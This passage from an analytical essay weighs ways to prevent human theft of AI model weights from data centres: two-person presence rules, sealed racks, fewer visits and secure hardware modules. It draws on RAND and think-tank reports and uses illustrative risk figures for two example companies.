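RAND also makes the observer's job easier at SL5. Several people must approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and the storage device can hold at most 1% of the full weights. For a one-terabyte model, the limit is 10 GB, so an ordinary DVD would qualify. An observer who sees someone take out a normal server drive can tell that it breaks the rule without knowing what is on it.

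### Other ways to lower the on-site risk

The next table compares the presence rule with three alternatives at the two example companies. Its figures are based on the assumptions that sealed racks halve the on-site risk and that hardware that cannot output weights cuts both the remote and on-site risks by 90%.

| Measure | Total risk, weak network | Total risk, strong network |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 24.0% | 4.0% |
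| Sealed racks | 23.2% | 3.0% |
| A tenth as many visits | 22.6% | 2.2% |
| Presence rule | 22.6% | 2.2% |
| Hardware that cannot output weights | 5.1% | 1.3% |

Making fewer visits can lower the risk as much as the presence rule does, without requiring anyone to stay alert. If 100 lone visits a year carry a combined theft risk of 2 percent, 10 visits carry about 0.2 percent, provided the risk of each visit stays the same. This calculation overstates the benefit when the thief is patient, because an agent who has prepared one theft needs only one visit and can wait for it. The two measures also work well together, since a company with 10 visits a year instead of 100 can send its best observers to every one.

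Rack seals can't prevent theft during authorized repairs, so if those repairs account for half of the on-site risk, even perfect seals would leave that half in place. A two-person presence rule limited to those repairs would cover the remaining risk and cost less than supervising the whole hall.

**Hardware that cannot output weights** lowers the risk more than any other measure in the table because it blocks both remote and physical routes to theft. RAND considers its proposed version, a specialized hardware security module, "far more robust" than the other approaches it describes, partly because the design seems less vulnerable to configuration mistakes. The module would not stop people from abusing the legitimate interface, and RAND knew of no working version in 2024.

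RAND's August 2026 proposal for secure inference sites is closer to something a company could build. But RAND recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes, so companies can't yet buy a finished product.

Hardware that never releases the weights still has to receive them. If a company can't train the model inside the device, RAND wants the company to load the weights onto the device within the isolated network and let no other storage device leave. During that transfer, the weights exist outside the hardware that will protect them. A second person would be especially useful then, and the company would need one only on days when it loads a device.

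### What to pay for first

A skeptic of the two-person rule would spend first on credentials, egress limits and firmware security. Most of the discovered thefts in the breach statistics happened over networks, and one remote flaw can affect far more machines than one technician can reach. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's review of existing standards for training sites, warns that an attacker who compromises management controllers or firmware can spread across an entire cluster. It recommends isolating the management network, treating it as one of the most sensitive systems, and vetting firmware suppliers.

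The same review describes checkpoints as portable copies of the model and recommends strong access controls wherever companies store them. It also warns that monitoring tools used on ordinary corporate networks may not be able to handle the traffic between machines in a training cluster. If a company can't inspect that traffic, it has more reason to watch and limit what leaves the cluster.

On these numbers, the skeptic is right about the first company. If better credentials reduce its remote risk from 20 to 15 percent, its total risk falls by 4.8 percentage points, more than three times the reduction from the presence rule. A company where stolen passwords still work should fix that before it hires observers.

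An advocate of the presence rule would reply that RAND also says investment in defending against one category of attack "does not compensate for gaps" in another, and names physical access and human intelligence among its examples. The Foundation for American Innovation's review likewise says that defending against physical attacks becomes more important when the likely attackers include states. The skeptic's point about scale is also weaker for theft than for sabotage, because a thief needs only one complete copy of the weights, while a saboteur may want to reach the whole cluster.

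The advocate has the stronger case at the second company. Even eliminating its remaining 1 percent risk of remote theft would lower its total risk by only about 1 percentage point, while the presence rule would lower it by 1.8 points. When the remote risk is this low, the next dollar spent on security probably does more good in the server hall.

RAND's position is compatible with both arguments. It says that one defense doesn't make up for another, which is a reason to cover every category but not to spend equally on each. RAND generally advises companies to get one level of security working well before investing in the next, and it includes supervised access only at SL5. As an exception, it advises companies that need to reach several levels within a few years to start early on measures that take a long time. RAND's experts also agreed more about which measures to include than about which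 ones contribute most to security, so the report isn't enough to determine the exact order.

The two-person rule and technical defenses may also draw on different resources. NDTV reports, citing one unnamed person, that an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. Those engineers can improve logins, firmware checks and egress limits, but a company doesn't need them to watch someone replace a memory module. Keeping one extra observer on duty around the clock takes about five employees, or roughly $750,000 a year at an assumed $150,000 each.

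Delay may be a bigger drawback than wages. A former OpenAI researcher quoted by NDTV wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is intense. If a repair must wait for a qualified observer, expensive machines may stand idle, and managers may become less willing to accept other security measures.

A company can introduce the presence rule in stages. It can first require two people to be present for repairs to machines that hold readable weights or keys, while its engineers work on credentials, firmware and egress limits. Extending the rule to every terminal and every visitor makes sense only after the company has closed the easier remote routes to theft.
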